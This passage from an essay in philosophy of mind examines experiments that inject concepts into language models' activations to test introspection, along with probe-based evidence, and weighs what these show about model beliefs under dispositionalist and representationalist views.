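The simplest way to learn about a model's inner states would be to ask it, if we could trust its answers. Lindsey tested whether a model could report a state he had planted in it. He recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. He then told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject "thoughts" into it, and added the difference to its activations. Claude reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the injection.

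With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, doesn't rely on what the model has already written, and comes from an inner representation *of* that state. He has only indirect evidence that the reports meet the last condition.

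Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may notice only that something is odd. They added trials in which they injected nothing and instead told the model, in the prompt, that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection on these trials too. The models failed to tell an odd prompt from an injection even when given both as options. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can often tell that something has happened without being able to say what, and tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

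A model can also have a state that it hardly reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a model and asked whether this had happened. The injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, although detection improved greatly with more helpful prompts. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that the model could be trained to name without error. Without that training, the model reported pain no more than it did in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. These reports were therefore poor evidence about the states, whether or not anything in the model resembled real pain.

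Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to report on something closer to belief. They sorted the strength of each competing answer into three levels, showed the models some examples and asked them to predict the level in new cases. Llama 3 70B was right about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple probe that did at least as well using only the network's initial numerical representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no access to the model's processing of the question. The probe may have relied on how common the names are, and the models could have done the same without examining their own states.

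Training may make some of a model's reports about itself more reliable. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models on decisions that reflected certain preferences, and some of the models came to describe those preferences accurately without being trained to describe themselves. The processes behind the decisions and the descriptions were more alike in these models than in models whose descriptions were wrong.

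For a dispositionalist, a self-report can be evidence of belief even if it involves no inner observation. In Hacker's example, someone who wonders whether he believes a shop is open thinks about the shop. A model asked whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia can likewise consider which city is the capital. If it says yes and also relies on that answer in its other behavior, its report matches its belief. A model that can't detect an injected thought about aquariums may therefore still be right about what it believes.

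### Two uses for the same evidence

Representationalists need evidence of this kind because, on their view, a model might have no beliefs even if it behaved like a believer. The experiments provide part of that evidence by showing that some models have inner states that carry information and guide their output, which distinguishes these models from Block's look-up machine. But Fodor also required states with parts that can recombine, and a truth direction doesn't have such parts. At best it resembles a mark of acceptance on a sentence, which would distinguish believing the sentence from merely considering it. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, the general direction did not improve answers. This is a greater problem for someone who expects a single such mark than for someone who allows a different one for each subject.

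A dispositionalist can treat a model's activations and weights as the underlying basis of its dispositions. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation. They recommend looking inside language models because the models' behaviour provided little evidence when they wrote in 2024. The models didn't plan far ahead, and nobody could pay them for winning a bet. Agents that carry out long tasks now provide much more behaviour to study. Herrmann and Levinstein also doubted that ascribing beliefs to a model would be useful if none of its representations met their conditions. Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted decisions without examining the network's internals, which suggests that ascribing beliefs can be useful before anyone has found such a representation.

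Inner evidence is still valuable to a dispositionalist, because nobody can test every circumstance. We know that an unstruck glass is fragile partly because we know how glass is made. Similarly, if a probe had correctly predicted which claims a model would rely on in thousands of varied tasks, it would give us some reason to expect the model to rely on a claim in an emergency that we can't safely stage. This reason would be weaker if the emergency were very unlike the tasks. In Poulis and colleagues' experiment, just adding "Is the following correct?" to a prompt made the truth direction for simple facts almost unrelated, in some layers, to the direction found without the question.

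Dispositionalists and representationalists would disagree if a probe's result conflicted with all of a model's behaviour. For example, a chatbot might act as if Canberra is the capital of Australia in every situation anyone can devise, saying so, planning trips accordingly and correcting people who say Sydney, while a probe indicates that it takes this to be false. A dispositionalist would conclude that the probe was wrong about this claim. A representationalist could insist that the probe had found the model's real belief, but would have to explain what makes it a belief about the capital if it never affects what the chatbot does.
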